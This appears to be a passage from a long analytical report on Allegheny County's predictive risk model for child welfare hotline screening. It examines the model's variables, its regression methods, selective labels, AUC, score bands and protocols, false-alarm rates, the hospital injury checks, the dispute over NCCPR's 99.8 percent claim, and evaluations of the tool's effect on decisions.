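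The chance of removal is 15 times higher in the heroin case, while the chance of violent injury is 20 times higher in the other. The model has no data on the father's violence, so it would probably give the boy a low score. If the boy is the only child in the household and scores 12 or below, the software now recommends closing the referral without an investigation, because every child is at least seven. The supervisor can override this, but the teacher has given no particular reason to. The screen would probably show the high-risk notice for the mother's case.

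A two-year-old who lives around heroin and goes without meals is still in real danger, and many people would want the county to visit. But it would be a mistake to read the notice as a warning of violence, or the boy's low score as a sign that he is safe. The gap concerns violence that nobody has yet mentioned, because a caller who alleges a beating sets off a CPS referral, which does not use the score.

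Under the high-risk protocol, staff were investigating only about 61 percent of the flagged General Protective Services (GPS) referrals. The main reason the Allegheny County Department of Human Services gives is that many of the flagged children are older and have a long history in the child welfare system, and the new allegation doesn't seem like abuse or neglect to the people taking the call. The agency says these teenagers do face a higher risk of serious injury, including self-inflicted injury. It has suggested steering them out of child welfare and into services that suit their needs better.

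## Turning records into a score and a high-risk flag

The software takes four steps to produce the notice that would appear for the mother addicted to heroin. It first gathers the county's records on everyone in her household. A formula uses those records to estimate each child's probability of removal, a ranking converts each probability to a score from 1 to 20, and a rule about scores and ages determines what the screener sees. The designers made choices at every step, and the simple choices near the end have a large effect on how many families the tool flags.

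### What goes in

When a screener runs the tool, the software looks up everyone on the referral, including the parents, the alleged perpetrator, other adults in the home and every child. Version 1 used each person's records of child welfare involvement, county jail bookings, juvenile probation, public benefits such as food stamps, and publicly funded mental health and drug treatment, along with the poverty rate of the family's ZIP code. The designers turned these data into more than 800 variables, based on whether each person had any history with a service, how much, and whether it fell within the past 90, 180, 365 or 548 days.

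Version 1 did not use the caller's allegations, so two calls about the same family on the same day, one about dirty clothes and one about a toddler left alone, could produce identical scores. Version 2 added the type of allegation, partly because screeners had always relied on it and a score that ignored it made little sense to them, and it also added birth records. The designers dropped the public benefits data and most of the mental health diagnoses because the county's systems had changed and the new records no longer matched the ones used to build the model.

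The Allegheny County Department of Human Services has published the list of variables in version 2, but it provides their weights only on request. The variables include the months a parent spent in jail over the past year, the mother's age and education when the child was born, whether she smoked before the pregnancy, and whether the call came in the morning. Another is whether Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, paid for the birth, so the model still contained a marker of poverty after the benefits records were removed.

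Gaps in the records can lower a score. The jail variables cover only the Allegheny County Jail, so a father who served his sentence elsewhere counts as having spent no time in jail. If the data behind a variable are missing, the software sets it to zero, the same value it gives someone with no history. Many groups of variables, but not all, include an extra variable that marks missing data, so the model can treat the two cases differently.

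Race is not an input. After the ethical review and long discussions with community groups, the county had decided that the designers could use race if it substantially improved the predictions, but it hardly did. Version 1 flagged 49 percent of the referrals involving a child who ever died or nearly died from maltreatment, with or without race. Adding race raised the Black share of the flagged group from 51 to 56 percent, and the designers recommended leaving it out. They acknowledged that other variables, such as criminal justice history, are correlated with race and would still carry some of its influence.

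### The first model

The designers worked from 76,964 records of referrals made between 2010 and 2014. Each record covers one child on one referral, so a child referred three times appears three times. The designers had enough earlier county data to fill in the variables for each record, and they could follow each child for two years after the referral.

The designers used probit regression, which multiplies each variable by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. (The county's later documents call the method logistic regression, which is closely related.) The main difficulty was deciding which of 800 candidate variables to keep. The designers estimated a weight for each variable, divided it by its margin of uncertainty to get a number called a t-ratio, and dropped every variable with a t-ratio below 1.6. They then repeated this on 50 random samples, each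 containing 30 percent of the records, and kept the variables with t-ratios above 2.2. This left 71 variables in the removal model and 59 in the re-referral model. The designers describe both cut-offs as rather arbitrary and say they chose them by trial and error.

They also warned against reading the weights as causes. If two variables carry almost the same information, the procedure may keep one and discard the other. A mother who asked which facts had raised her score could get an accurate list of variables and still not learn much about why her family was at risk.

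The designers compared the model with a few simpler rules. One flagged every referral on which somebody had been the subject of at least two earlier referrals in the past year. That rule covered 21 percent of the sample, and 15 percent of those children entered foster care within two years. Among the 21 percent with the highest model scores, 27 percent did. The comparison somewhat favors the model, because the designers had used the whole data set to choose its variables, but the gap is large enough that the model probably predicts placement better than the rule.

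### Learning from the cases that staff chose

The removal model is trained only on investigated children, who account for 46,503 of the 76,964 records in the version 1 data. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, because the outcome, or label, is available only for cases that somebody selected. *A case study of algorithm-assisted decision making in child maltreatment hotline screening* (Chouldechova, Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues, 2018), written by several of the tool's designers and a statistician at Carnegie Mellon University, lists it among the main unsolved problems with the tool.

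Selective labels can overstate the risk to families whom staff left alone. They can also put families in the wrong order, which is worse for a tool that produces a ranking. Suppose 100 reported families each have a parent with an old jail record, and staff investigate only the 40 whose callers sound alarmed. A court removes a child from 12 of the 40, and would have removed a child from 3 of the other 60 if staff had investigated them too. Staff investigate all of another 100 families, who have a new baby, and a court removes a child from 20. Among investigated families, the removal rate is higher for those with a jail record, 30% compared with 20%, but it would have been only 15% if staff had investigated all of them.

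The true rates are 15 percent for the families with the jail record and 20 percent for the families with the baby. In the training data, which contain only the investigated families, the rates are 30 percent and 20 percent. A model trained on these records would rank the families with the jail record higher, although the families with the baby are at more risk. The numbers are invented, but staff in Allegheny County did investigate some kinds of family more readily than others. Until the tool's launch, they could not close a GPS referral involving a child aged six or under without sending someone to check on the child. The training data also include CPS referrals, all of which the county investigates.

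Researchers who study bail have a similar problem, because they can't observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released. They can partly solve it by comparing strict judges with lenient ones, provided that courts assign cases more or less at random and judges decide independently. This doesn't work well at the hotline, because screeners and supervisors sit together and influence each other's decisions. In a preliminary check, Chouldechova and colleagues found that the models performed well on closed referrals when someone soon reported the family again and the county then investigated. This is mildly reassuring, but a closed case that prompts another call is likely to be one of the more serious ones, and the check can't cover families nobody reported again.

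### LASSO, and how well the models rank

The team began rebuilding the model in April 2017, and version 2 went into use at the end of 2018. The team started with 82,211 child records and 451 variables. Staff had carried out investigations in 45,801 of those records. The team fitted the model on 32,224 of these and tested it on the other 13,577.

The designers used LASSO, a regression that penalizes the size of every weight. This shrinks most weights, and any variable that doesn't improve the predictions enough to outweigh the penalty gets a weight of exactly zero, which removes it from the formula. That left 126 variables. To decide how strong the penalty should be, they split the fitting records into ten parts, repeatedly fitted the model on nine and tested it on the tenth, and chose the penalty that ranked children by risk most accurately.

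The AUC, or "area under the curve", measures how well the model ranks children by risk. It is the chance that the model gave a higher score to a randomly chosen investigated child whom a court removed from home within two years than to a randomly chosen investigated child whom it didn't. Random scores would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1. Sources report values from 0.72 to 0.78 for the Allegheny tool, and the values differ mostly because they come from different models or different tests.

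| Model and test | Outcome | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1, as first reported | Removal within two years, if investigated | 0.76 (0.77 with race added) |
| Version 1, as first reported | New referral within two years, if screened out | 0.72 (0.73 to 0.74 with race added) |
| Version 1, rebuilt and retested | Removal within two years, if investigated | 0.74 |
| Version 2 | Removal within two years, if investigated | 0.76 |

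The highest AUC figures come from the designers' 2019 description of version 2, which gives 0.769 to 0.783 for version 1, slightly above the values in their original tables. In the same document, the designers acknowledge that the original AUC was too high. When they first tested version 1, they split the records at random, so one sibling could be in the data used to fit the model and another in the data used to test it. Courts often remove siblings together, so the fitting data partly revealed the outcomes in the test data. The designers had also picked the 71 variables using all the records, including the test records. Chouldechova and colleagues corrected the procedure and got 0.74.

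The correction affected another model much more. In early 2017 the designers tried a random forest, which averages the predictions of hundreds of decision trees. They reported an AUC of 0.88 and recommended adding a flag based on the model. With the corrected split, a random forest reached only 0.77. The drop most likely occurred because a flexible model with hundreds of variables can identify a household from its particular combination of records, and so predict for one child what happened to a sibling.

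For version 2, the random forest, another tree-based method and LASSO all scored about 0.76, while an ordinary logistic regression scored only 0.64. The county chose LASSO because a list of weights is easier to install and debug than hundreds of linked trees. That was a sensible reason, since the tool depends on several databases, any of which can change. In January 2019, within weeks of the launch, the county had to update the model because the available data had changed.

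The gain in AUC from 0.74 to 0.76 is modest, and the two figures come from different test samples. Version 2 ranked Black children slightly less accurately (0.74) than other children (0.77). All these tests used only investigated children, so the selective labels problem affects the AUC as well as the model. Because the AUC doesn't depend on how common removal is, it can't show what share of the flagged families are false alarms.

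### Twenty bands

Screeners see the model's predicted probability as a score from 1 to 20. To set the scores, the designers ranked the child records by predicted probability and divided them into 20 groups of equal size. A child who scores 20 has a predicted probability in the top 5 percent, and a child who scores 1 is in the bottom 5 percent. Scores of 18 to 20 make up the top 15 percent.

Chouldechova and colleagues write that the choice of a 1-to-20 scale "was not a principled decision" and that the team was reconsidering it, but Version 2 kept the scale. Each band holds the same number of children, but the bands cover very different ranges of risk. Most children have a low probability of removal, so the lower bands are narrow, while the top band runs from fairly high to extremely high risk. Two children who both score 19 may differ more in risk than one who scores 6 and one who scores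 10.

The cut-points come from past referrals, so the share of families above them can change. In *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County* (2023), Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, two Stanford University researchers under contract to the county, applied the later scoring to families reported before the tool existed. They found that 22.0 percent of the children in GPS cases from January 2015 to July 2016 would have fallen under the high-risk protocol, compared with 25.4 percent after October 2019. Either the mix of reported families had changed or the records on them had grown, and the tool flagged a larger share of children even though no one had lowered the threshold.

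### One score for the household

Showing only the household's highest score makes sense because an average could hide one endangered child whose three siblings are doing well. But it also means that the share of referrals the tool flags is larger than the share of children who score in the top bands.

In the version 1 data, the 76,964 child records came from 36,840 referrals, or 2.1 children per referral. At that rate, 100 referrals would include 210 children, and about 31 of them (15 percent) would score 18 or higher. The tool would flag 31 referrals if each of those children lived in a different household, and about 16 if they always lived in pairs. Version 2 actually flagged about 24 percent of referrals, which implies roughly 1.3 high-scoring children per flagged household. This is probably why some descriptions of the tool say it flags the top 15 percent and others say about a quarter.

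This effect is stronger for large families. If siblings' scores were unrelated, the chance that at least one of *n* children would score 18 or higher would be 1 − 0.85ⁿ, which is 15 percent for one child, 28 percent for two, 39 percent for three and 48 percent for four. The real differences are smaller because siblings share parents and much of their history, so their scores tend to be similar, but each extra child still gives a family another chance of a high score. The ACLU's audit later examined how design choices like this one affect different groups of families.

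A score of 13, well below the high-risk flag, was about typical for a household under version 1, though a supervisor might have found it somewhat worrying. The scale is set so that the average child scores 10.5, but when the designers applied version 1 to past cases, the highest score on a referral averaged between 13.0 and 13.5 in every year from 2010 to 2016. Some of the gap may have arisen because version 1 used the higher of two models' scores, a practice that ended with version 2.

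### The high-risk and low-risk protocols

In version 1, the mandatory screen-in applied when any child's removal score was 18 or higher, though supervisors could override it. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services said the aim was to catch as many as possible of the children who had died or nearly died from maltreatment. The threshold caught 60 of the 123 referrals involving these children. But in most of the 123, the death or injury came before the referral or at about the same time. Only 18 of the 123 had a score from a call made more than 50 days before the event, when an investigation might have prevented it.

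While rebuilding the model, the team planned to lower the threshold to 16, which would have put a quarter of all children above it. Version 2 kept the threshold at 18 but added an age condition and a second protocol for low scores.

| Protocol in version 2 | When it applies | What the screener sees | What staff can do | Estimated share of referrals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk | Highest score above 17, and at least one child aged 16 or under | A notice, with no number | Investigate, unless a supervisor overrides the protocol and records a reason | 24 percent |
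| Low-risk | Highest score below 11, and no child under 12 | A notice recommending a screen-out, with no number | Close the referral, or investigate without needing a supervisor's approval | 4 percent |
| Neither | All other referrals | The number, on a bar from green (1) to red (20) | Decide freely | 72 percent |

As the county words the high-risk rule, the high score and the qualifying age can belong to different children. A 17-year-old who scores 19 puts the household under the protocol if she has a five-year-old brother, even if he scores 4. The protocol doesn't apply if she is the only child. The rule covers children aged 16 or under, but the notice on the screen refers to children "under age 16".

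Version 1 showed the screener the score and an additional alert. Version 2 shows a notice without the score, and the notice looks the same for a household that barely reaches 18 and for one where three children score 20. A supervisor deciding whether to override the protocol can't see that difference, which may matter to the decision. But hiding the score also keeps people from mistaking a 20 for near-certain removal.

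The rules and the model have both changed since, and studies of "the tool" often cover more than one version.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| August 2016 | Version 1, with a removal model, a re-referral model and the mandatory screen-in |
| November or December 2018 | Version 2, with LASSO weights, removal as the only outcome, and the two protocols |
| January 2019 | Updated LASSO model, after a change in the available data |
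| July 2019 | Version 3 |
| October 2019 | Wider low-risk protocol |

The county says version 2 started in December 2018, while Rittenhouse and colleagues say November. Version 3 was still the latest model when they finished their 2026 study, so the AUC figures above are for two models that the county no longer uses. In an endnote, they also give the cut-off for the original low-risk protocol as below 10 instead of below 11.

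The last change in the table made the low-risk protocol much broader. Since October 2019 it has applied when the highest score is 12 or lower and no child is aged six or under. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince found that 8.7 percent of children in GPS cases then fell under it. The invented eight-year-old with the violent father can fall under the wider rule, but he would have been too young for the original one.

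## Counting false alarms and missed children

The AUC doesn't show a supervisor how often families flagged as high risk go on to lose a child to foster care, but the designers also published figures that do. They tested version 2 on investigated referrals that they had kept out of the model-building data. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services reports that the high-risk rule flagged 23.8 percent of these referrals, and that a court removed at least one child within two years in 47.6 percent of those flagged. It also reports that the rule flagged 53.7 percent of all the referrals that led to such a removal.

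These percentages are enough to fill in a table for every 1,000 investigated referrals.

| | A child removed within two years | No removal within two years | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged as high risk | 113 | 125 (false positives) | 238 |
| Not flagged | 98 (false negatives) | 664 | 762 |
| Total | 211 | 789 | 1,000 |

Slightly more than half of the flags were false alarms, and the rule missed 46 percent of the removals. The text of the same document gives slightly different percentages (25, 43 and 55), so the counts are approximate. Courts removed only about 55 percent of children with the top score of 20. The low-risk rule covered 41 of the 1,000 referrals, and a court removed a child in 3 of them.

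The share of false alarms depends a good deal on which referrals are counted. *Developing Predictive Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (Vaithianathan, Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues, 2017) tested version 1 on all past referrals, including those that staff had closed. In the mandatory screen-in group, 22.3 percent ended in a removal within two years. About 78 percent did not, compared with 52 percent in the version 2 test, but this doesn't mean the tool improved by 26 points. Removals are less common after closed referrals, which the version 2 test left out. That test also counted a whole referral as a success if a court removed any child on it, whereas the version 1 figures appear to count children separately.

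### Why the same flag does worse when the harm is rarer

The share of flags that are right is the positive predictive value, and it depends on three quantities. Sensitivity is the share of cases with the outcome that the rule flags, here 113 of 211, or 53.7 percent. Specificity is the share of cases without the outcome that the rule leaves alone, here 664 of 789, or 84.2 percent. The base rate is 21.1 percent, since 211 of the 1,000 referrals led to a removal. Then:

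positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [(sensitivity × base rate) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

The share of flags that are correct is the number of correct flags divided by the total of correct flags and false alarms. For removals, correct flags make up 0.537 × 0.211, or 0.113, of all cases, and false alarms make up 0.158 × 0.789, or 0.125. Dividing 0.113 by their sum, 0.238, gives the 47.6 percent in the designers' results.

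Suppose the same rule, with the same sensitivity and specificity, has to find children with an abuse injury serious enough for a hospital visit, and that 5 in every 1,000 reported children have one. Among 10,000 children, 50 have the injury and the rule flags 27 of them. It also flags 15.8 percent of the 9,950 other children, which is about 1,570, so only 1.7 percent of the flags are correct. The rule separates the two groups as well as it did before, but the group without the outcome is now so much larger that a 15.8 percent error rate within it produces far more false flags than correct ones.

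A flag is 3.4 times as likely for a case with the outcome as for one without it (53.7 percent divided by 15.8 percent), so it multiplies the odds of the outcome by 3.4. The odds rise from about 27:100 to about 91:100 for removals, and from 1:199 to about 1:59 for the injury. For half the flags to be right for the injury at the same sensitivity, the designers would have to raise the specificity from 84.2 to about 99.7 percent. They couldn't do that with a threshold that flags a quarter of all children, because the flags would far outnumber the children with the injury, as with AURA in Los Angeles.

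Real models can also have a lower positive predictive value when the outcome is rarer. *Pediatric firearm risk prediction in trauma centers and after discharge* describes a model for children, 1.1 percent of whom had firearm injuries, and another for adolescents, 9.2 percent of whom did. Sensitivity was 31.2 percent for the children and 34.7 percent for the adolescents, and specificity was about 95 percent for both. The positive predictive value was 6.9 percent for the children and 41.3 percent for the adolescents, although the children's model had the higher AUC, 0.787 against 0.763.

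### Checking the scores against hospital records

Removal is only a proxy for harm, so the designers also looked for a measure from outside the child welfare system. They used records from UPMC Children's Hospital of Pittsburgh, where most children in the county go for hospital care. For version 1, a trusted third party matched names, birth dates and social security numbers for 64,371 children who had been the subject of a report. About a quarter of them had visited the hospital between 2002 and 2015. The designers gave each child the highest removal score from any of the child's referrals and compared injury rates across the scores.

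Vaithianathan and colleagues found hospital visits for physical assault among 3.14 percent of children who scored 20 and 0.18 percent of those who scored 1, a ratio of 17. For accidental falls the rates were 5.25 and 3.79 percent, a ratio of 1.4. The score therefore seems to carry information about violence, because falls should have risen with it about as steeply as assaults if high-scoring children merely went to the emergency room more often, perhaps because their families had no regular doctor. Some of the assaults may have been teenagers' fights, though, which most people wouldn't call child abuse.

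In *Hospital Injury Encounters of Children Identified by a Predictive Risk Model*, published in *JAMA Pediatrics* in August 2020, Vaithianathan, Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues studied 47,305 children referred between April 2010 and May 2016. They compared children in the top 5 percent of risk scores with those in the bottom half.

| Hospital or emergency visits, per 100 children | Top 5 percent of scores | Bottom half of scores |
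|---|---|---|
| Injury from any cause | 14.5 | 4.9 |
| Abuse injury | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| Suicide attempt or self-harm | 1.0 | 0.1 |

Injuries of any kind were about three times as common in the top group, and abuse injuries and self-harm were about ten times as common. According to Child Welfare Monitor's *Using algorithms in child welfare*, a blog post that defends such tools, injuries rose with the score, and more steeply from 17 upwards.

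The figure of 2.0 per 100 can include injuries that happened before the call, so it is not a top-scoring child's chance of suffering an abuse injury afterward. The hospital records started in 2002, eight years before the first referral in the study, and ended in December 2015, about four months before the last. For a child first reported in 2016, any injury in the records must have happened before the report. The order matters because an injury can help produce a high score. A doctor who suspects abuse will usually report it, and the report, with any investigation or foster placement that follows, becomes history that raises the child's later scores.

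The designers knew about this problem. When they repeated the check for version 2, they did it four ways. Two counted injuries whether they came before or after the scored referral, and two counted only those that came after. Scores rose with injuries in all four. But the Allegheny County Department of Human Services also published odds ratios for visits after a referral, and these are much smaller than a tenfold difference. Compared with other children, those on referrals that met the high-risk rule had 1.46 times the odds of a later abuse injury, 1.73 times the odds of any injury, and 1.71 times the odds of a suicide attempt.

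Part of the gap between 10 and 1.46 comes from the comparison groups. The 2020 study compared the highest scores with the whole lower half, while the odds ratios compare about a quarter of referrals with all the rest, including many children who scored 15 or 16. Counting only later injuries may also explain some of the gap. The 1.46 figure is closer to what a supervisor needs to know, because it measures the actual flag against injuries that came afterward. If a quarter of the children were on flagged referrals, about 33 of every 100 children who later had an abuse injury would have been among them, compared with 25 if the same share of referrals had been picked at random.

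The designers added cancer as a placebo test. Abuse doesn't cause cancer, so if the scores had tracked cancer visits, they would probably have been picking up something general about poor health or hospital use. The 2020 study found no association. For version 2, the overall odds ratio for cancer was 1.23, which could easily be chance, but among children who were not Black it was 1.68 (95 percent confidence interval 1.16 to 2.43), slightly higher than the 1.60 for abuse injuries in the same group. Cancer is rare and this may be a fluke, but the county's conclusion that the tool "is accurately identifying children at risk of abuse-related injuries only" was too strong. In the county's own table, the flag was more closely related to injuries in general than to abusive ones.

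### Forty-seven children at each end of the scale

The 2020 rates give rough numbers of children, though these are estimates from rounded rates, not counts that the designers published. The top 5 percent of 47,305 is about 2,365 children, and 2.0 per 100 of them is 47. The bottom half is about 23,650 children, and 0.2 per 100 of them is also 47. Because 0.2 could be anything from 0.15 to 0.25 before rounding, the number in the bottom half could be anywhere from 35 to 59.

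A critic can point out that about 98 of every 100 children in the top group had no recorded abuse injury, so anyone who took a score of 20 to mean that a child had been beaten, or soon would be, would nearly always be wrong. A critic can also point out that the low scorers included about as many injured children as the very highest scorers.

The same numbers also support using the tool. An agency would have to visit about 50 top-scoring children to reach one with a recorded abuse injury, compared with about 500 children from the bottom half of scores. An office with time for only some visits would reach far more of these children by starting with the highest scores. The score can therefore work well for deciding where to look first, even though it is a very bad way to determine what has happened in a family.

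The abstract gives no injury rate for the 45 percent of children in between, which complicates both arguments. If their rate were between 0.2 and 2.0 per 100, they would add 43 to 426 injured children. The top 5 percent would then have included 9 to 34 percent of all children with an abuse injury, and at least two-thirds would have scored lower. A New Zealand model that two of the same designers worked on did somewhat better with a larger high-risk group. According to the American Academy of Pediatrics, half of the children hospitalized for maltreatment injuries had been in the top 10 percent for risk at birth.

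Some of the 98 in 100 were probably harmed. Parents who injure a child may avoid the hospital or go to a different one, doctors miss cases, and a child who goes hungry may never have an injury to record. The county had also investigated many of the top-scoring children and placed some in foster care, which may have prevented injuries that would otherwise have counted as correct predictions. Doctors can also mistake an accident for abuse, which makes the count of abused children too high. These errors don't come close to explaining the gap between 2 and 100.

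The model has also missed children in the most serious cases. Of the children who died or nearly died from maltreatment more than 50 days after a call, the designers could calculate a removal score for 18. Half of these children scored 14 or below, under the score of 18 that triggers the flag. Children whom the hospital treated for an assault within two years after a referral scored 14.96 on average, about three points higher than children treated after an accidental fall but still below the threshold.

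### The 99.8 percent claim

*Pittsburgh's child welfare predictive analytics model has a failure rate* (29 September 2020), a post on the advocacy group NCCPR's blog, used the same hospital study to put the Allegheny tool's failure rate at "up to 99.8%". NCCPR argued that only 0.2 percent of the children who scored 20 had turned up at the hospital with an abuse injury, so investigating the other 99.8 percent would be for nothing.

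NCCPR's figure matches the abstract that circulated in 2020, which gave the rates per 1,000 children, since 2.0 per 1,000 is 0.2 percent. Contemporary Pediatrics' *Using maltreatment to predict hospitalization for injury rate* (2020), a news item published three days after the study, has the same per-1,000 rates. So does a copy of the abstract by Vaithianathan and colleagues that remains on Microsoft's research site. In PubMed, the main index of medical papers, the abstract now has the same numbers per 100. Neither version includes an explanation of the change.

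The confidence intervals show whether the published injury figures are percentages or rates per 1,000. For a share *p* measured in a group of *n* children, a 95 percent interval extends about 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) on either side. A figure read as a rate per 1,000 represents a tenth as many injuries as the same figure read as a percentage, so its interval should be much wider relative to its size.

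| Group and outcome | Rate | Published interval | Expected interval if the rate is per 100 | Expected interval if the rate is per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 5 percent, any injury | 14.5 | 13.1 to 15.9 | 13.1 to 15.9 | 9.7 to 19.3 |
| Top 5 percent, abuse injury | 2.0 | 1.5 to 2.6 | 1.4 to 2.6 | 0.2 to 3.8 |
| Bottom half, any injury | 4.9 | 4.7 to 5.2 | 4.6 to 5.2 | 4.0 to 5.8 |

The rates fit only if they are per 100, not per 1,000. An interval as narrow as 13.1 to 15.9 per 1,000 would require about 28,000 children in the top 5 percent, but the whole study had only 47,305. In the 2017 analysis at the same hospital, the rate of assault visits among children with a score of 20 was 3.14 percent, which is also much closer to 2.0 percent than to 0.2 percent.

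The corrected version of NCCPR's figure is therefore 98 percent. NCCPR had allowed for error by supposing that the tool was five times more accurate than the study suggested, which would still have made it wrong 99 percent of the time. The true rate was ten times higher, which hardly changes the conclusion. NCCPR was wrong about the number but mostly right that a family with a score of 20 is very unlikely to have a child with a recorded abuse injury. It also had a fair complaint about the designers' publicity, because their summary describes a "considerably heightened" risk of injury without giving rates, so a reader could not tell that the heightened risk was 2 percent.

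The further claim that these investigations were "for nothing" is harder to defend. It treats every investigation without a hospital-recorded abuse injury as a waste, although the referrals at issue mostly allege neglect and a court removed about 55 percent of the investigated children who scored 20. NCCPR would answer that removal is the system's own decision and that neglect often just means poverty. That is a serious objection to using removal as the outcome to predict, but it is separate from the claim of a 99.8 percent error rate and would apply even if the model predicted removals perfectly.

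If only deaths and near-deaths count, about 99.8 percent of the tool's flags were false alarms. Roughly 0.1 percent of the children in the version 1 data died or nearly died, and about half of them were in the 24 percent of referrals that the tool flagged, so about 2 in every 1,000 flagged children had such an event. Most of these events happened before the referral or around the same time, so even fewer flags correctly forecast one.

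### What an AUC of 0.76 does and doesn't count

The AUC measures only how well the scores rank children. It involves no threshold for flagging a child, so it can't be used to count wrong flags. Some people, whether they favour the tool or think they are being neutral, mistake it for the rate of correct predictions. They would wrongly conclude from an AUC of 0.76 that 24 percent of predictions are wrong, and that the 15,768 referrals of 2017 included nearly 3,800 errors.

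Accuracy, the share of predictions that are correct, can be calculated from the table of 1,000 referrals. The rule was right about the 113 removals it flagged and the 664 other families it did not flag, for an accuracy of 78 percent. That is close to 76 only by coincidence. A rule that flagged nobody would have been useless, but it would have been right about 789 families, for an accuracy of 79 percent. Its AUC would have been 0.5.

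About 9.7 percent of the records in the version 1 data ended in a removal within two years, so predicting that no child would ever be removed would have been about 90 percent accurate. High accuracy is therefore very weak evidence that the tool works well. In a February 2018 reply to the county, Eubanks objected to the journalist Dan Hurley's statement in the *New York Times Magazine* that the tool was 90 percent accurate, and she was right to ask for better measures of error. But she also took the fact that staff had closed roughly 30 percent of the highest-risk cases as evidence of an unacceptable error rate. Supervisors close referrals before anyone has visited the family, so the closures show how often staff disagreed with the tool, and either could have been wrong.

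Pac, Glied and colleagues (2026), in *Medicaid claims alone have high sensitivity but low specificity*, built a model to detect abuse and neglect from the insurance claims of children in New York State. They report 98.5 percent sensitivity, 9.5 percent specificity and 75 percent accuracy, and conclude that the model finds nearly all the affected children by flagging a large number of children. But 26.6 percent of the children in their sample had a diagnosis code for suspected or confirmed maltreatment, and at that base rate the reported sensitivity and specificity would give an accuracy of about 33 percent. Swapping the two figures gives 75 percent, so the labels may be reversed. If so, the model correctly cleared 98.5 percent of the unaffected children but found only 9.5 percent of the affected ones. Its accuracy was still 75 percent because most of the children were unaffected, and calling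 every child unaffected would have scored 73 percent.

Researchers disagree about whether the AUC itself is to blame. In *The Misuse of AUC*, Kwegyir-Aggrey, Gerchick and colleagues (2023), researchers at Brown University and the ACLU, argue that developers of high-stakes risk tools use it to defend their choice of model without understanding what it measures. *On Fixing the Right Problems in Predictive Analytics* (2024) replies that their paper makes technical errors and treats accuracy as the gold standard, and that most of its worries would apply to any single measure. The Allegheny tool's designers wrote that the results at the county's high-risk and low-risk thresholds mattered more than the AUC, and they published those results. The problem in Allegheny is that people quote the AUC instead.

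### The ethics review's answer

The county commissioned Dare and Gambrill to review the tool partly because it would wrongly label some families. They argue that errors are not in themselves an objection, since any model will make some at any threshold. They call the ethical questions "essentially and unavoidably comparative" because an agency that rejects the tool must still decide which families to visit, and its staff will also get some of those decisions wrong.

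Dare and Gambrill also propose ways to make a false alarm less harmful. Experienced staff should be free to decide what to do about a high score, and should know how often such tools misjudge families. Any response to the score should be supportive and as unintrusive as possible. Only trained people who need the score should see it, and they must not treat a high-risk family as though it had already done something wrong. Families never consented to this use of their records, but Dare and Gambrill argue that a call about a child provides some grounds to look at them, which would be missing if every child were scored at birth. They also say the tool should only use records that a diligent screener was already entitled to check.

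The comparative argument is sound as far as it goes, but it needs evidence comparing the tool with the alternatives. Dare and Gambrill state that predictive models make fewer errors than checklists and even very good professionals. They wrote before the tool had screened a live call, so they can't have observed this in Allegheny. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services nevertheless says on its current web page that Dare and Gambrill found the tool ethically appropriate particularly because it "improved accuracy compared to prior approaches".

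The designers' historical figures allow a rough comparison between staff decisions and the tool. Before the tool, staff screened in about 48 percent of GPS records, and 13 percent of those children entered foster care within two years, against 5 percent of the children they screened out. Version 1 put a similar share of records, 51 percent, in its top two risk groups, and about 15 percent of those ended in foster care, against about 3 percent of the rest. Staff had therefore screened out about 29 of every 100 records that later ended in foster care, while the tool placed about 17 of every 100 in its lower-risk groups.

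That is an advantage for the tool, but a smaller one than talk of tenfold differences suggests. The comparison is biased toward the tool because its designers built the model on many of the same records, and toward the staff because investigations lead to some removals that would not otherwise happen. There is no sign of an advantage for deaths and near-deaths. Staff had screened in 11 of the 21 children, and half of the 18 children with a score had one of 15 or above.

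The tool looks better when compared with a checklist. Vaithianathan and colleagues compared version 1 with Structured Decision Making, a scored questionnaire that California caseworkers fill in. The 7 percent of families whom the questionnaire rated as very high risk had a removal rate of 13 percent over 18 months. Among the top 7 percent by the Allegheny model, 36 percent of children were placed over two years. Placement was also more common in the Allegheny sample overall, at 9 percent against 5, so it is fairer to compare each high-risk group with the average for its own sample. The rate was about four times the average for the Allegheny model and somewhat under three times for the questionnaire.

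The county describes the review as independent, but the designers' 2017 report lists both Dare and Gambrill as members of the consortium that won the contract to build the tool. NCCPR adds that one of the reviewers had written papers with one of the designers. The reviewers' arguments can still be judged on their merits, and their point about comparison is hard to dispute. But their statement that the models are more accurate than any alternative is unsupported and deserves little weight.

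Even a tool that performs better than the old hotline might not be worth having. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University who reviewed Eubanks's *Automating Inequality* (2018) in SIAM News, thought it unclear that the Allegheny tool performed worse than any other system. He was much more doubtful that the benefits of such tools outweighed the harm to poor families from lost privacy, alienation and the possible loss of their children. Dare and Gambrill partly anticipate this concern. They borrow a rule from medical screening, that nobody should screen for a condition without a treatment to offer, and ask what good it does to diagnose more asthma if no effective treatment follows. They also warn the county against using the tool as a reason to cut staff or services. By their reasoning, a false alarm is tolerable only if the resulting visit is a decent one and the help offered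 works.

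## Comparing decisions before and after the tool

Dare and Gambrill's test for the tool is whether staff make better decisions with it than they did without it. The AUC doesn't measure this because it describes only the scores, and it would still be 0.76 if every screener ignored them.

An accurate model can fail to improve decisions. Staff may already be investigating the families it ranks highest, so a high score changes nothing. Supervisors may override the scores that are right and follow the ones that are wrong. A low score may also reassure a screener who would otherwise have acted on something alarming in the call, making the decision worse even though the model ranks families accurately overall.

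Comparing decisions from before August 2016 with later ones can show that decisions changed. To show that the tool changed them, a researcher also has to rule out other changes at the same time as the cause.

*Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool* (Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, 2019) reports that county staff screened in 48.2 percent of the children on GPS referrals before the tool and 46.2 percent afterwards. The rate had been falling by about 0.45 points a month before the launch, and the decline stopped after it. If the rate would otherwise have kept falling, the tool led to more investigations, even though the rate was lower than before.

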